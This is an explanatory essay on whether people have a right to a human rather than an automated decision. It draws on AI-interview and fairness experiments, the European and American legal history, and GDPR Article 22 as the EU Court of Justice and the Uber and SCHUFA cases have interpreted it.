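At his hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm but never replied. Chatbots can now ask follow-up questions, and the best evidence about them comes from real job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer or an AI agent that spoke with them and adapted to their answers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports 53,660 applications in these two groups. Human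 recruiters made every hiring decision, so the experiment varied only the interviewer.

Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. In a further group that could choose, 78% picked the AI, according to Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025). Jabarian told Chicago Booth, his business school's magazine, that applicants reported half as much gender discrimination after an AI interview as after a human one. These applicants do not seem to have felt degraded, but they may have chosen the AI for practical reasons. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that the AI offered earlier appointments and that applicants found it significantly less natural than a person.

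Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) knew that software was conducting their research interviews and still rated it polite, clear and impartial. They rated its compassion lower, but still favourably. Research interviewees in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) cared less about sympathetic phrases than about evidence that the bot had taken in what they said, and sympathy without that evidence struck them as fake. When the stakes were high, they took the use of a bot as a sign that the organisation did not value their time.

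None of this covers the best test of Waldron's argument, in which a chatbot lets someone explain herself, answers her points and then refuses her itself. Applicants may be happy to talk to software when they know a person will read the transcript.

### What job seekers choose

Scenario studies usually don't specify how often the decider makes mistakes, so participants may prefer humans because they expect fewer errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) addressed this by stating the error rate in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems whose features varied at random.

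| Feature | Increase in the chance of choosing the system, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued human review about as much when a system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. Wang and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than three percentage points. If applicants wanted review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it much more at the higher error rate. The researchers think applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, as Lind and Tyler would expect.

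Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that applicants may lose faith in review when a company's system makes many mistakes. People who compare lists of features may also just count the attractive ones, without working out how one affects the usefulness of another. The error rate strongly affected their choices, so they clearly noticed it, but they may not have connected it with the review.

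### A human in name only

Wang and colleagues offered two kinds of human decision. In one, the AI made suggestions and a human decided every case. In the other, the AI screened applicants first and a human chose among those who passed, so no human saw the applicants the AI rejected. This difference could matter a great deal to a rejected applicant, but the first arrangement was only three percentage points more popular.

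Experiments on court decisions show a similar result. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation. The combination closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithm, even when the human barely looked at the case. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human makes a bad automated process look legitimate. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found that 264 participants saw a joint decision by a human and AI as about as fair as a purely human one.

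If the van owner reacted as most of these participants did, the ten-second clerk would satisfy her nearly as well as the loan officer. Lending may be different, though. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues in which adding a human supervisor to an automated loan decision did not make it seem fairer. They also cite research by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it.

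### Feeling insulted and suffering a wrong

These ratings alone cannot establish a dignitary harm. A customer who is prejudiced against the loan officer's race may feel humiliated when she refuses him, but the bank does not wrong him by letting her decide. People can also feel respected when they have been wronged. Suppose the bank's chatbot asks the van owner about her father, thanks her for her honesty, and deletes the conversation before the refusal goes out. She may feel respected, although the bank has treated her answer as worthless and deceived her. A bank that cared only about satisfaction scores would find it cheaper to make the chatbot more polite than to consider what applicants tell it.

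People's feelings still matter morally. Humiliation is bad in itself, and people who think a court unfair may be less willing to obey it. What counts as disrespect also depends partly on convention. If an organisation knows that people see being handed to a bot as a sign of indifference, and uses one anyway to save a little money, those people have some reason to feel slighted. But conventions change. Many people once thought it rude to make callers talk to an answering machine, and few do now.

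### Robophobia

Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argues in *Robophobia* (2022) that the preference for human deciders is often a harmful bias. People tolerate far greater risks from each other than from machines. A single fatal crash can turn them against self-driving cars, even if those cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. Woods finds the same pattern in hospitals, courts and the armed forces, where people prefer a human to a machine that performs better. On this view, a right to a human decision would give this bias legal force.

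The hiring experiment gives Woods some support. Job seekers valued having a human decide about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Taken literally, this result means many of them would accept three times as many mistakes to have a human decide. The participants who refused to believe the bail algorithm was accurate may also have been biased, although distrust is often sensible in real life, where applicants can rarely check a company's claims about its software.

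But a preference is a bias only if it keeps the person from getting what they want. A patient who chooses a gentle dentist over a slightly more skilful one is not biased. If the van owner wants someone to consider her explanation, and knows that the decision may be less accurate as a result, she has made no mistake for Woods to correct. Some of what looks like fear of machines may also be a wish for control. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people became far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm once they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

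Woods's argument is more persuasive when other people bear the consequences of the preference. An applicant who asks for a less accurate loan officer takes most of the risk herself. A ban on automated refusals would impose that officer on everyone, including people like the majority in the recruitment experiment, who chose to talk to the machine.

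## Why did Europe write this right into law and the United States not?

European legislators acted long before anyone ran these experiments. France banned some automated decisions in 1978, when hardly any existed, and in 1995 the European Union told every member state to adopt a similar rule. The United States also passed its first laws on personal records in the 1970s, but none gave people a right to a human decision. The history supports only part of the common explanation that Europeans value dignity while Americans value freedom from government.

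### Germany's object formula

Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig proposed that the state violates dignity when it reduces an actual human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. *Objektformel* (Bratiloveanu, 2014) traces this "object formula" to Kant's principle of treating people as ends.

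Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first applied the idea to government data after the authorities fined a woman in Bavaria 100 marks for refusing to complete a 60-question survey of 1% of the population. The disputed questions were about holidays, such as where people had gone and whether they had stayed at a campsite. In its *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969*, the court wrote that treating someone as a "mere object of the state" would violate dignity, so the state could not catalogue a person's entire personality, even anonymously. But it upheld the survey because a holiday is not secret by nature.

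In 1970 the Court narrowed the formula when it largely upheld a law that let officials secretly tap telephones and replaced court review with other controls. The majority reasoned that people often have to submit to the law as its objects, and that this violates their dignity only if the treatment shows contempt for their worth as persons. Such contempt would be hard to find in a bank that scores every loan application the same way.

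A census planned for 1983 caused much wider alarm. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who may have their personal data and how it may be used. The judges reasoned that people may stay away from a demonstration if they expect the authorities to record their presence, and that this harms democracy. They also held that the law had to prevent anyone from becoming a "mere information object". The Court upheld most of the census but struck down the rules that let statistical offices check answers against local registers and pass them to other authorities.

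In both cases, German judges used dignity to limit what information the state could collect and share. They did not derive from it a right to have a human make decisions. The objection to passing on census answers would stand even if a clerk read every file and made every decision that followed. German legislators did not derive such a right from dignity either. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, notes that neither the state of Hesse's early data law nor the first federal one dealt with automated decisions.

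### The French ban

The European rule came from France, after a scandal over government files. The SAFARI project would have used a single identity number across all public records. When the press attacked it in 1974, the prime minister forbade new links between files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission to protect privacy and liberties. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had harmed anyone's liberty. Private agencies, for example, were offering to identify untrustworthy workers for employers but had not yet computerised their files. The commission still recommended acting at once, because computer use was growing fast and most safeguards would take time to work.

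The government's bill banned fully automated decisions only in courts and public administration. Djeffal reports that parliament extended the ban to private organisations and made it stricter for judges. The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), covers decisions that involve a judgment about someone's behaviour. Courts may not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person at all, while officials and businesses may use a profile as long as it isn't the only basis. People also have a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. The van owner could have relied on both rules against a bank that refused her on her score alone, if a court agreed that the score was a judgment about her behaviour.

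Djeffal summarises the reasons given in a Senate report of 1977. The senators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", although they admitted human decisions were fallible too. They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially when a decision required interpreting the law. The second fear is easier to defend than the first. If an official can answer every complaint by saying that the computer decided, the affected person has nobody to argue with, however accurate the computer is.

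Under the first article of the French law, computing must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties. "Human identity" is close to dignity, but the legislators didn't use the word "dignity". They also could not have taken their rule from the German census judgment, which came five years later.

### One country's rule becomes Europe's

At first, few countries copied France. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty of 1981 contained no such rule, and Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, counts fewer than a handful of national laws with one before 1995. The rule spread because the European Commission wanted personal data to move freely between member states, which required similar protection everywhere. The Commission proposed a directive, a law that sets out what each member state's own legislation must achieve.

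The European Commission gave two main reasons for including a rule on automated decisions. In 1990 it argued that people have an interest in taking part in important decisions about them, and lose their influence when a powerful institution decides solely from their "data shadow". In its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992), it warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The first reason resembles Waldron's argument for hearings. The second describes what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence should lead one to reject it. Automation bias is a strange reason to require a human, since it suggests that the human may simply accept the computer's result.

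The Commission's examples show that it intended a narrow rule. An employer could not reject a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test, but a cash machine could refuse a customer who had exceeded her credit limit, because the machine did not assess her personality. A bank could approve loans by score alone, but if the score was negative, it had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying the final answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. Under the Commission's approach, the van owner's application would have gone to the loan officer.

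The Commission objected only to automatic refusals, so it was mainly trying to protect people from bad results and from having no say in them. If being judged by a machine were degrading in itself, an automatic approval would be as degrading as a refusal. The Commission's commentary on the article does not mention dignity. Bygrave reads a concern for dignity into the worry about data shadows, and suggests that the insult of being judged by a machine might sometimes itself count as a significant effect. That is a possible reading of the final text, which no longer required the decision to be adverse, but it goes further than the reasons the drafters gave.

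The European Parliament proposed allowing automated decisions whenever the person consented. The Commission rejected this because a job-seeker has little power to bargain with an employer. It did allow exceptions for contracts, with safeguards if the person did not get what she had asked for. Djeffal cites a report that the member states' governments disagreed about whether to have a rule at all.

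Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate their creditworthiness, reliability, conduct or similar traits. Bygrave explains that a member state could comply either by banning such decisions or by letting people object to them. Italy banned them for courts and public authorities but gave people only a right to object to those made by private businesses. Someone who objected successfully could require the organisation to review its criteria, but not to change them.

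The right had little effect in practice, and few Europeans went to court over being judged by machines. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score fell outside the rule because it only prepared for a decision that someone at the lender would make. In the two decades before the GDPR replaced Article 15, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg never ruled on the article's meaning.

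### American law protects the record

The United States had a dispute much like the SAFARI affair almost a decade earlier. In 1965 government advisers proposed a national data centre that would pool federal records for statistical use. At hearings the following year, Congressman Cornelius Gallagher warned of a "computerized man" who would lose his individuality and have his standing in society measured by a computer. The government abandoned the plan. Gallagher's warning was similar to concerns raised in the French Senate, but the laws Congress later passed dealt with a different problem.

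The first was the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulated the private bureaus that sell reports on people's debts and payments. Bureaus had to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. A lender that refused someone because of a report had to name the bureau, and the applicant could then learn what was in her file and dispute it. The bureau had to reinvestigate and delete anything it could not verify.

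These rights would have helped the van owner if her file had wrongly recorded an unpaid debt, but not if the file was correct and she only wanted the bank to know she had been nursing her father.

In 1973 a committee advising the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, with the computer scientist Willis Ware in the chair, published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. It proposed a "code of fair information practice" built on five principles:

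1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what their records contain and how organisations use them.
3. They must be able to prevent an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. They must be able to correct or amend their records.
5. Organisations must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

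The American committee was worried about power as well as accuracy. It thought computers were making it easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. The European Commission made almost the same complaint about data shadows in 1990 but chose a different remedy. The committee wanted people to have a say in what the record contained and who used it, whereas the Commission wanted them to have a say in the decision itself.

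Ware's committee wanted its code to cover all automated personal data systems, public and private, but the Privacy Act of 1974 applied the code only to federal agencies. Under the Act, people can see and correct their records. An agency that uses records to make a decision about someone must keep them accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to that person. If it meets this standard, it can leave the decision to a computer without breaching the Act.

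Congress came closer to the European rule in 1988, when it regulated federal agencies that compare databases to find people claiming benefits improperly. An agency could no longer stop someone's payments just because a computer had found a match. It generally had to verify the information independently first, notify the person and give her time to contest it. The main aim was again to catch false matches, but the claimant also got a chance to answer.

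### Dignity against liberty

The best-known explanation for the difference comes from James Whitman, a legal historian at Yale. In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004), he argues that continental Europeans understand privacy as a form of dignity, centred on controlling how others see them, and regard the press as the main threat to it. Americans, he argues, understand privacy as liberty, above all from government intrusion in their homes.

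Whitman traces the European view to old laws of honour and insult, which once protected aristocrats and later protected everyone. Waldron's history of dignity is similar. Whitman also distinguishes France, where courts developed privacy law largely in disputes about honour, the press and embarrassing photographs, from Germany, where jurists built a more philosophical theory of personality and its free development.

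His contrast fits the Privacy Act, which restrains only the federal government, but not the Fair Credit Reporting Act, since Congress regulated private credit bureaus four years before it regulated federal agencies' files. It also fits the European cases badly. SAFARI and the German census were both government projects, the fear that people would stay away from demonstrations is a fear for liberty, and the French commission had "liberties" in its name.

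American law has its own tradition of dignity. In the 1890 article that started American privacy law, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis based the right to be let alone on an "inviolate personality". In 1964 the legal scholar Edward Bloustein argued that the many American privacy claims all protect human dignity. In 1970 the Supreme Court invoked dignity when it required a hearing before officials cut off welfare. In *Privacy in Atlantis*, Kang and Buchner (2004) staged a debate about privacy between "market-talk" and "dignity-talk" and found core similarities in what the two sides would require.

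The larger problem is that Whitman's theory is about exposure. A bank can refuse the van owner without revealing anything about her, so a culture that protects people's public image has no particular reason to object to software making the decision. His history helps explain why European lawyers readily defended the rule in terms of dignity once they had it, but not why the French wrote it.

### What a computer does to a person

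Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology law at Georgetown University, argues in *The right to a human in the loop* (2017) that the two sides diverged because they formed different political ideas of what automatic processing does to people. European law treated it as a threat to a person's dignity and responded by involving a human. American law encouraged full automation and treated computers as fair and objective.

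American lending law strongly supports this view. In the early 1970s many lenders ignored part of a wife's income because she might have a baby, and Black applicants had good reason to distrust a bank manager's instincts. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and extended it two years later to cover race and age, among other things. The 1976 version let a lender count age in a scoring system that was "empirically derived" and statistically sound, provided the system did not mark down elderly applicants. A loan officer relying on personal judgment had less freedom to consider age. A decision based on a score could look like an improvement to someone whom a prejudiced manager had turned away.

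European drafters were worried partly because computers had a reputation for objectivity. The French commission devoted a section of its report to the need to be able to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether to be more suspicious of people or computers as decision-makers. Americans who had seen officials and bank managers discriminate had reason to want them to have less discretion, while the French senators worried about officials hiding behind a machine. Both fears were reasonable, and neither depended on valuing dignity more than the other side did.

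But Jones's contrast is too sharp if it implies that each side held a single view. Gallagher feared the computerised man, the 1988 Congress did not trust a computer match enough to let it stop a payment, and the Commission accepted that a score could approve a loan. Jones describes even the European right as "subtle". In an earlier article, Jones criticised laws built around automation for neglecting how people and machines depend on each other, and argued that humans will always be in the loop. Article 15 is open to this criticism because so much depended on whether a decision was "solely" automated.

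### Values and legal form

European countries regulate personal data mainly through one general law covering government and business, whereas American statutes deal separately with credit bureaus, federal agencies and other bodies. Article 15 of the directive therefore applied to banks, employers and insurers in every member state, including countries whose legislators had never thought about the question. Britain, which had no constitutional guarantee of dignity, adopted the rule in 1998 because the directive required it. In the United States, someone who wanted a similar right would have had to persuade Congress to add it to one statute after another.

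Bygrave expected the rule to matter most in the private sector, since some countries already gave people broad rights of appeal against government decisions. The general form made a difference in the van owner's case, because neither due process nor the Privacy Act binds a private bank.

Legal form does not explain the whole difference, though. If Congress had accepted the 1973 committee's whole plan, the United States would have had a general data law covering every bank, but the van owner still could not have demanded a human decision. None of the plan's five principles provides for one. To create that right, lawmakers had to see a problem in the automated judgment as well as in the record. French legislators did in 1977, but the Americans who drafted the main statutes mostly did not.

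The rule appeared in France mostly because of values and beliefs about computers, and it covers so much of Europe mostly because of its legal form. A general devotion to dignity explains less than either. Germany had the strongest constitutional commitment to dignity but no rule of this kind until the directive required one. If the governments that doubted Article 15 had prevailed in the early 1990s, most Europeans would probably have had no such right, even with the same culture and constitutions. Culture does not fix the American position either. By 2020, Huq saw American law, especially criminal justice, moving in Europe's direction.

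## What does Article 22 of Europe's data protection law require?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. For two of these, it lists safeguards that the organisation must offer. The article replaced Article 15 of the 1995 directive in May 2018 and, unlike a directive, binds banks, employers and most public bodies directly. The Court of Justice did not rule on it until December 2023, so lawyers had to guess for more than five years how the Court would interpret it.

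### When the article applies

The van owner can rely on Article 22 only if the bank made a decision about her, the decision was based solely on automated processing, and it affected her seriously enough.

The refusal letter is plainly a decision. The issue in the 2023 case was who made that decision, which is harder to say when a credit agency calculates the applicant's score and the bank merely compares it with a cut-off.

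Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Article 15 covered only such evaluations, but European regulators read Article 22 as also covering the automatic calculation of a benefit from the claimant's age and hours of work. On their reading, the law no longer makes the Commission's old distinction between a personality test and a cash machine. A cash machine's refusal of a withdrawal will still usually fall outside the rule, but only because the effect on the customer is small.

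A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the examples of cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. The van owner never had a right to the €15,000, so the refusal doesn't change her legal position, and she has to show a "similarly significant" effect instead. Hers meets that test because a recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles.

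Under their guidelines, regulators judge less obvious cases by whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or excludes her from something. One of their examples is a credit card company that cuts a customer's limit because of how other people who live in her area and shop at the same places have behaved. Most targeted advertising falls below the threshold.

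Like Article 15, Article 22 covers good effects as well as bad ones. Automatic approval of a loan creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so the article applies to approvals as well as refusals. Legislators could have limited the rule to *adverse* legal effects, as they did in the EU directive on police data, which they adopted alongside the GDPR. The wider scope has had little practical importance, since people who get their loan rarely complain about how the decision was made.

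### How much the human has to do

Under the regulators' guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a decision is solely automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it reviews it and considers all the relevant data. An organisation that routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people is still making solely automated decisions if no one has any real influence on the result. When assessing a system's risks, an organisation should also record how much its staff are involved and at what stage.

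The loan officer meets this standard, but the clerk does not. Many real reviewers would fall between them. A bank might give its clerk formal authority to override the score but show her no other data. Or it might show her the whole file but question her manager every time she disagrees with the software. The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no minimum rate of disagreement, which was probably the right choice. A reviewer who never overrides the software may be rubber-stamping, or she may be reading every file and finding that the software is usually right.

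The Amsterdam court of appeal applied the test on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems picked up signs of fraud. It argued that the software only flagged the accounts and that a specialist risk team then investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge, or shown that their part in the closures was much more than symbolic. The judges therefore treated the closures as solely automated decisions and held that the drivers were entitled to an explanation of the logic behind them.

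Uber lost because it could not prove what its staff did. The court did not need to find that no human had looked at the drivers' cases. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense because a driver with a closed account cannot find out who in another country opened his file, or for how long. It also gives companies a reason to record what their reviewers look at. A company could still produce impressive records of a review that had no substance, and a court that sees only job descriptions and training certificates might not notice.

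The other rulings that day covered more routine matters, including how the companies' software allocated rides and set pay. Ola's system assigned drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which influenced the work it offered them. The court held that such automated decisions could affect drivers significantly. Losing one fare matters little, but a driver's income comes from thousands of these allocations. Both companies argued that they had to protect trade secrets and stop drivers from gaming the system, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold all useful information from drivers.

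### When a score is already a decision

A bank can satisfy the Amsterdam test and still rely mostly on another company's software. In Germany that company is often SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, which sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to meet her payments. Under the Federal Court of Justice's 2014 ruling, SCHUFA had no duties to the applicant under the rule on automated decisions because it did not make the decision, and the lender had none if an employee signed the refusal.

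The Court of Justice rejected this view on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

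The Court said that a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that producing the score was profiling. The remaining question was how the score affected the applicant. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received too low a score refused the loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that when a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score itself significantly affects the person.

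The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The lender would have a duty to explain but usually could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. Treating the score itself as a decision gives the duty to SCHUFA, which has that information.

The Court's test depends on how far the score determined the outcome, not on how long the clerk looked at her screen. If the van owner's bank had bought its score from an agency and almost always followed it, hiring a clerk to confirm refusals would not take the agency outside Article 22. This makes the test harder to evade than one based on human presence. It is also awkward for the agency, because its legal position now depends on how its customers use the score. The same score could count as a decision if a bank relies on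 it, but not if the bank's officers weigh it against a conversation with the applicant. An agency that sells to hundreds of lenders may not know how each of them uses its scores.

The test is also difficult to apply because high agreement between scores and lenders' decisions has two possible explanations. Staff may be lazy, or the score may be good evidence and careful officers keep reaching the same conclusion. The Court did not have to decide between these explanations, since the Wiesbaden court had already described low scores as almost decisive. A later court might have to, and would then need the sort of evidence about reviewers that Uber failed to provide in Amsterdam.

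### A ban that nobody has to invoke

The SCHUFA judgment also settled the argument about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must exercise. The wording favours a right. The article refers to "the right not to be subject" to certain decisions, and it appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. The police data directive, by contrast, explicitly tells member states to prohibit such decisions, and legislators could have used the same verb in the GDPR if they had wanted a ban.

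The structure of Article 22 supports reading it as a ban. When the contract or consent exception applies, the affected person can still demand human intervention. If the main rule only let her demand human intervention, she would have roughly the same right whether or not an exception applied, and the exceptions would have almost no effect. They make sense only if the bank may not automate such decisions unless an exception applies.

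The Court sided with the regulators. It called the rule a "prohibition in principle" and said that a decision can breach it even if the person affected never invokes it. This matters most for people who never learn that software refused them, probably the majority of those it refuses.

The largest penalty so far under the prohibition came on 21 August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities coordinate their work, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently shut out those whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Netherlands because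 Uber has its European headquarters there. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the system.

Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half the maximum. Uber has stopped the practice. It has also appealed, so the courts may reduce or cancel the fine.

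Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", so an appeal after a driver had lost his income would not have met her complaint. She also objected in principle to a computer making decisions "on its own" that have major consequences, and that objection would apply even to a driver who had committed fraud. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) carries a similar translation of her words.

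### Three ways around the ban

A bank may make a solely automated decision about a person if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she gives explicit consent. In all three cases, the bank may use sensitive data, such as information about her health or ethnicity, only with her explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law, and it must also protect her interests.

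The most natural exception for banks is the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary". The regulators interpret this word strictly in their guidelines. An automated decision is not necessary if the bank could achieve the same goal with an effective method that intrudes less on people's privacy. But the regulators accept that volume can make human decisions impractical. For example, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to discard the irrelevant ones before anyone draws up a shortlist. The Court of Justice considered a different article of the GDPR in a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data. It held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable and the company has no workable, less intrusive alternative.

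If the same standard governs Article 22, the van owner's bank would struggle to show that its scoring system is necessary. It employs loan officers who can assess a €15,000 application, as they did for decades before it bought the system. An online lender that has no branches and promises an answer within a minute has a better argument, although it created the necessity itself by choosing to operate that way. Oddly, then, the more staff a lender has already replaced with software, the more easily it can argue under the strict reading that it needs the software.

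Governments usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Germany, for instance, allows fully automated administrative decisions where a legal provision permits them and they involve no discretion or judgment. This limit is sensible if the purpose of a human decision is to let someone consider the individual case, because a human adds little when the rule leaves nothing to consider. Article 22 requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards but leaves their content to the legislature, so the right to demand human intervention, which the article guarantees under the other two exceptions, is not automatic.

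SCHUFA's business depends on this exception too. A person who applies to a bank for a loan normally has no contract with the credit agency and may never have agreed to be scored. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one German provision, a section of the federal data protection act, might authorise SCHUFA's scores, and it seriously doubted that the section was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. If the section is incompatible, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for the scores on which lenders strongly rely. SCHUFA might still argue that it can rely on the applicant's future contract with the bank, because Article 22 refers to a contract between the person and "a" controller, meaning an organisation responsible for the data, and the bank is one.

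Explicit consent is probably the weakest exception, though it looks like the simplest. The GDPR allows it despite the Commission's earlier worry about unequal bargaining power, but consent counts only if the person gives it freely. A bank that tells the van owner to tick a box or go without a loan gives her little choice. To get valid consent, the bank should let people who refuse the automated process see a loan officer on the same terms. If it can do that for everyone who asks, it has little need for the exception.

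### The safeguards, and what the bank must explain

When the bank relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The guidelines apply the same standard to this review after the decision as to human involvement before it. The reviewer must be able to change the result and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the applicant provides. So the van owner could tell the reviewer about the year she spent nursing her father, and the reviewer would have to take it into account, though the bank would not have to agree with her.

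Article 22 does not explicitly give people a right to reasons for an automated decision. A recital mentions an explanation of the decision, but recitals do not create rights, and scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a "right to explanation". The binding provision is the right of access to one's own data, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

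The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that the customer could not afford it. The customer asked for an explanation, but the information the agency supplied suggested that the customer's credit was rather good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given enough information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation. The dispute then went to another court, which asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

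Under the judgment, the agency must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to this customer's data to reach this result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step of the computation is not enough, since most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the van owner, a sufficient answer might be that she was refused the loan because her earnings dipped two years ago, and that she would have passed with steady earnings.

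This kind of explanation shows her what to change, or what to dispute if the figure is wrong, but not whether it was reasonable to count a gap in earnings so heavily, which may be what she most wants to argue about. It could also describe one factor accurately and omit several others that would have changed the result just as easily.

Credit agencies had relied on trade secrecy for years. The Court held that an agency claiming trade secrecy must show the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the person's, case by case. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

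### Error, discrimination or dignity?

The Court of Justice did not base its reasoning on dignity in either case, though it could have relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Court and begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. Neither Article 22 nor the recital that explains it mentions dignity, although the GDPR uses the word in an article on employees' data.

In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice said that Article 22 protects people against the particular risks that automated processing poses to their rights and freedoms. It explained those risks by citing recital 71, which covers inaccurate data, errors in the calculation, and discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, political opinion or health. The recital's first remedies are technical: organisations should use sound statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies and keep errors to a minimum.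 These concerns about error and discrimination are instrumental reasons of the kind that Kaminski considers dominant, and an American court would find them familiar.

The Court linked human review to error even more plainly in an earlier judgment on a different law. *Ligue des droits humains*, decided in June 2022, concerned an EU directive under which police computers check air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court required officers to review every match individually by non-automated means before anyone acts on it, partly because the automated checks were so often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, officers found that at least five out of six people the checks picked out were false matches. With so many false matches, human review is easy to defend without appealing to dignity.

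Concerns about error and discrimination do not explain everything that Article 22 requires. If they were the only concerns, a bank that could prove its scoring system more accurate and less biased than its loan officers should be free to use the system alone, but the article contains no such exception. One could defend the omission on practical grounds, because the bank holds the evidence, regulators would struggle to check thousands of claims of superior accuracy, and a flat rule is easier to enforce. Article 22 would then be a precaution against bad decisions that sometimes also blocks good ones.

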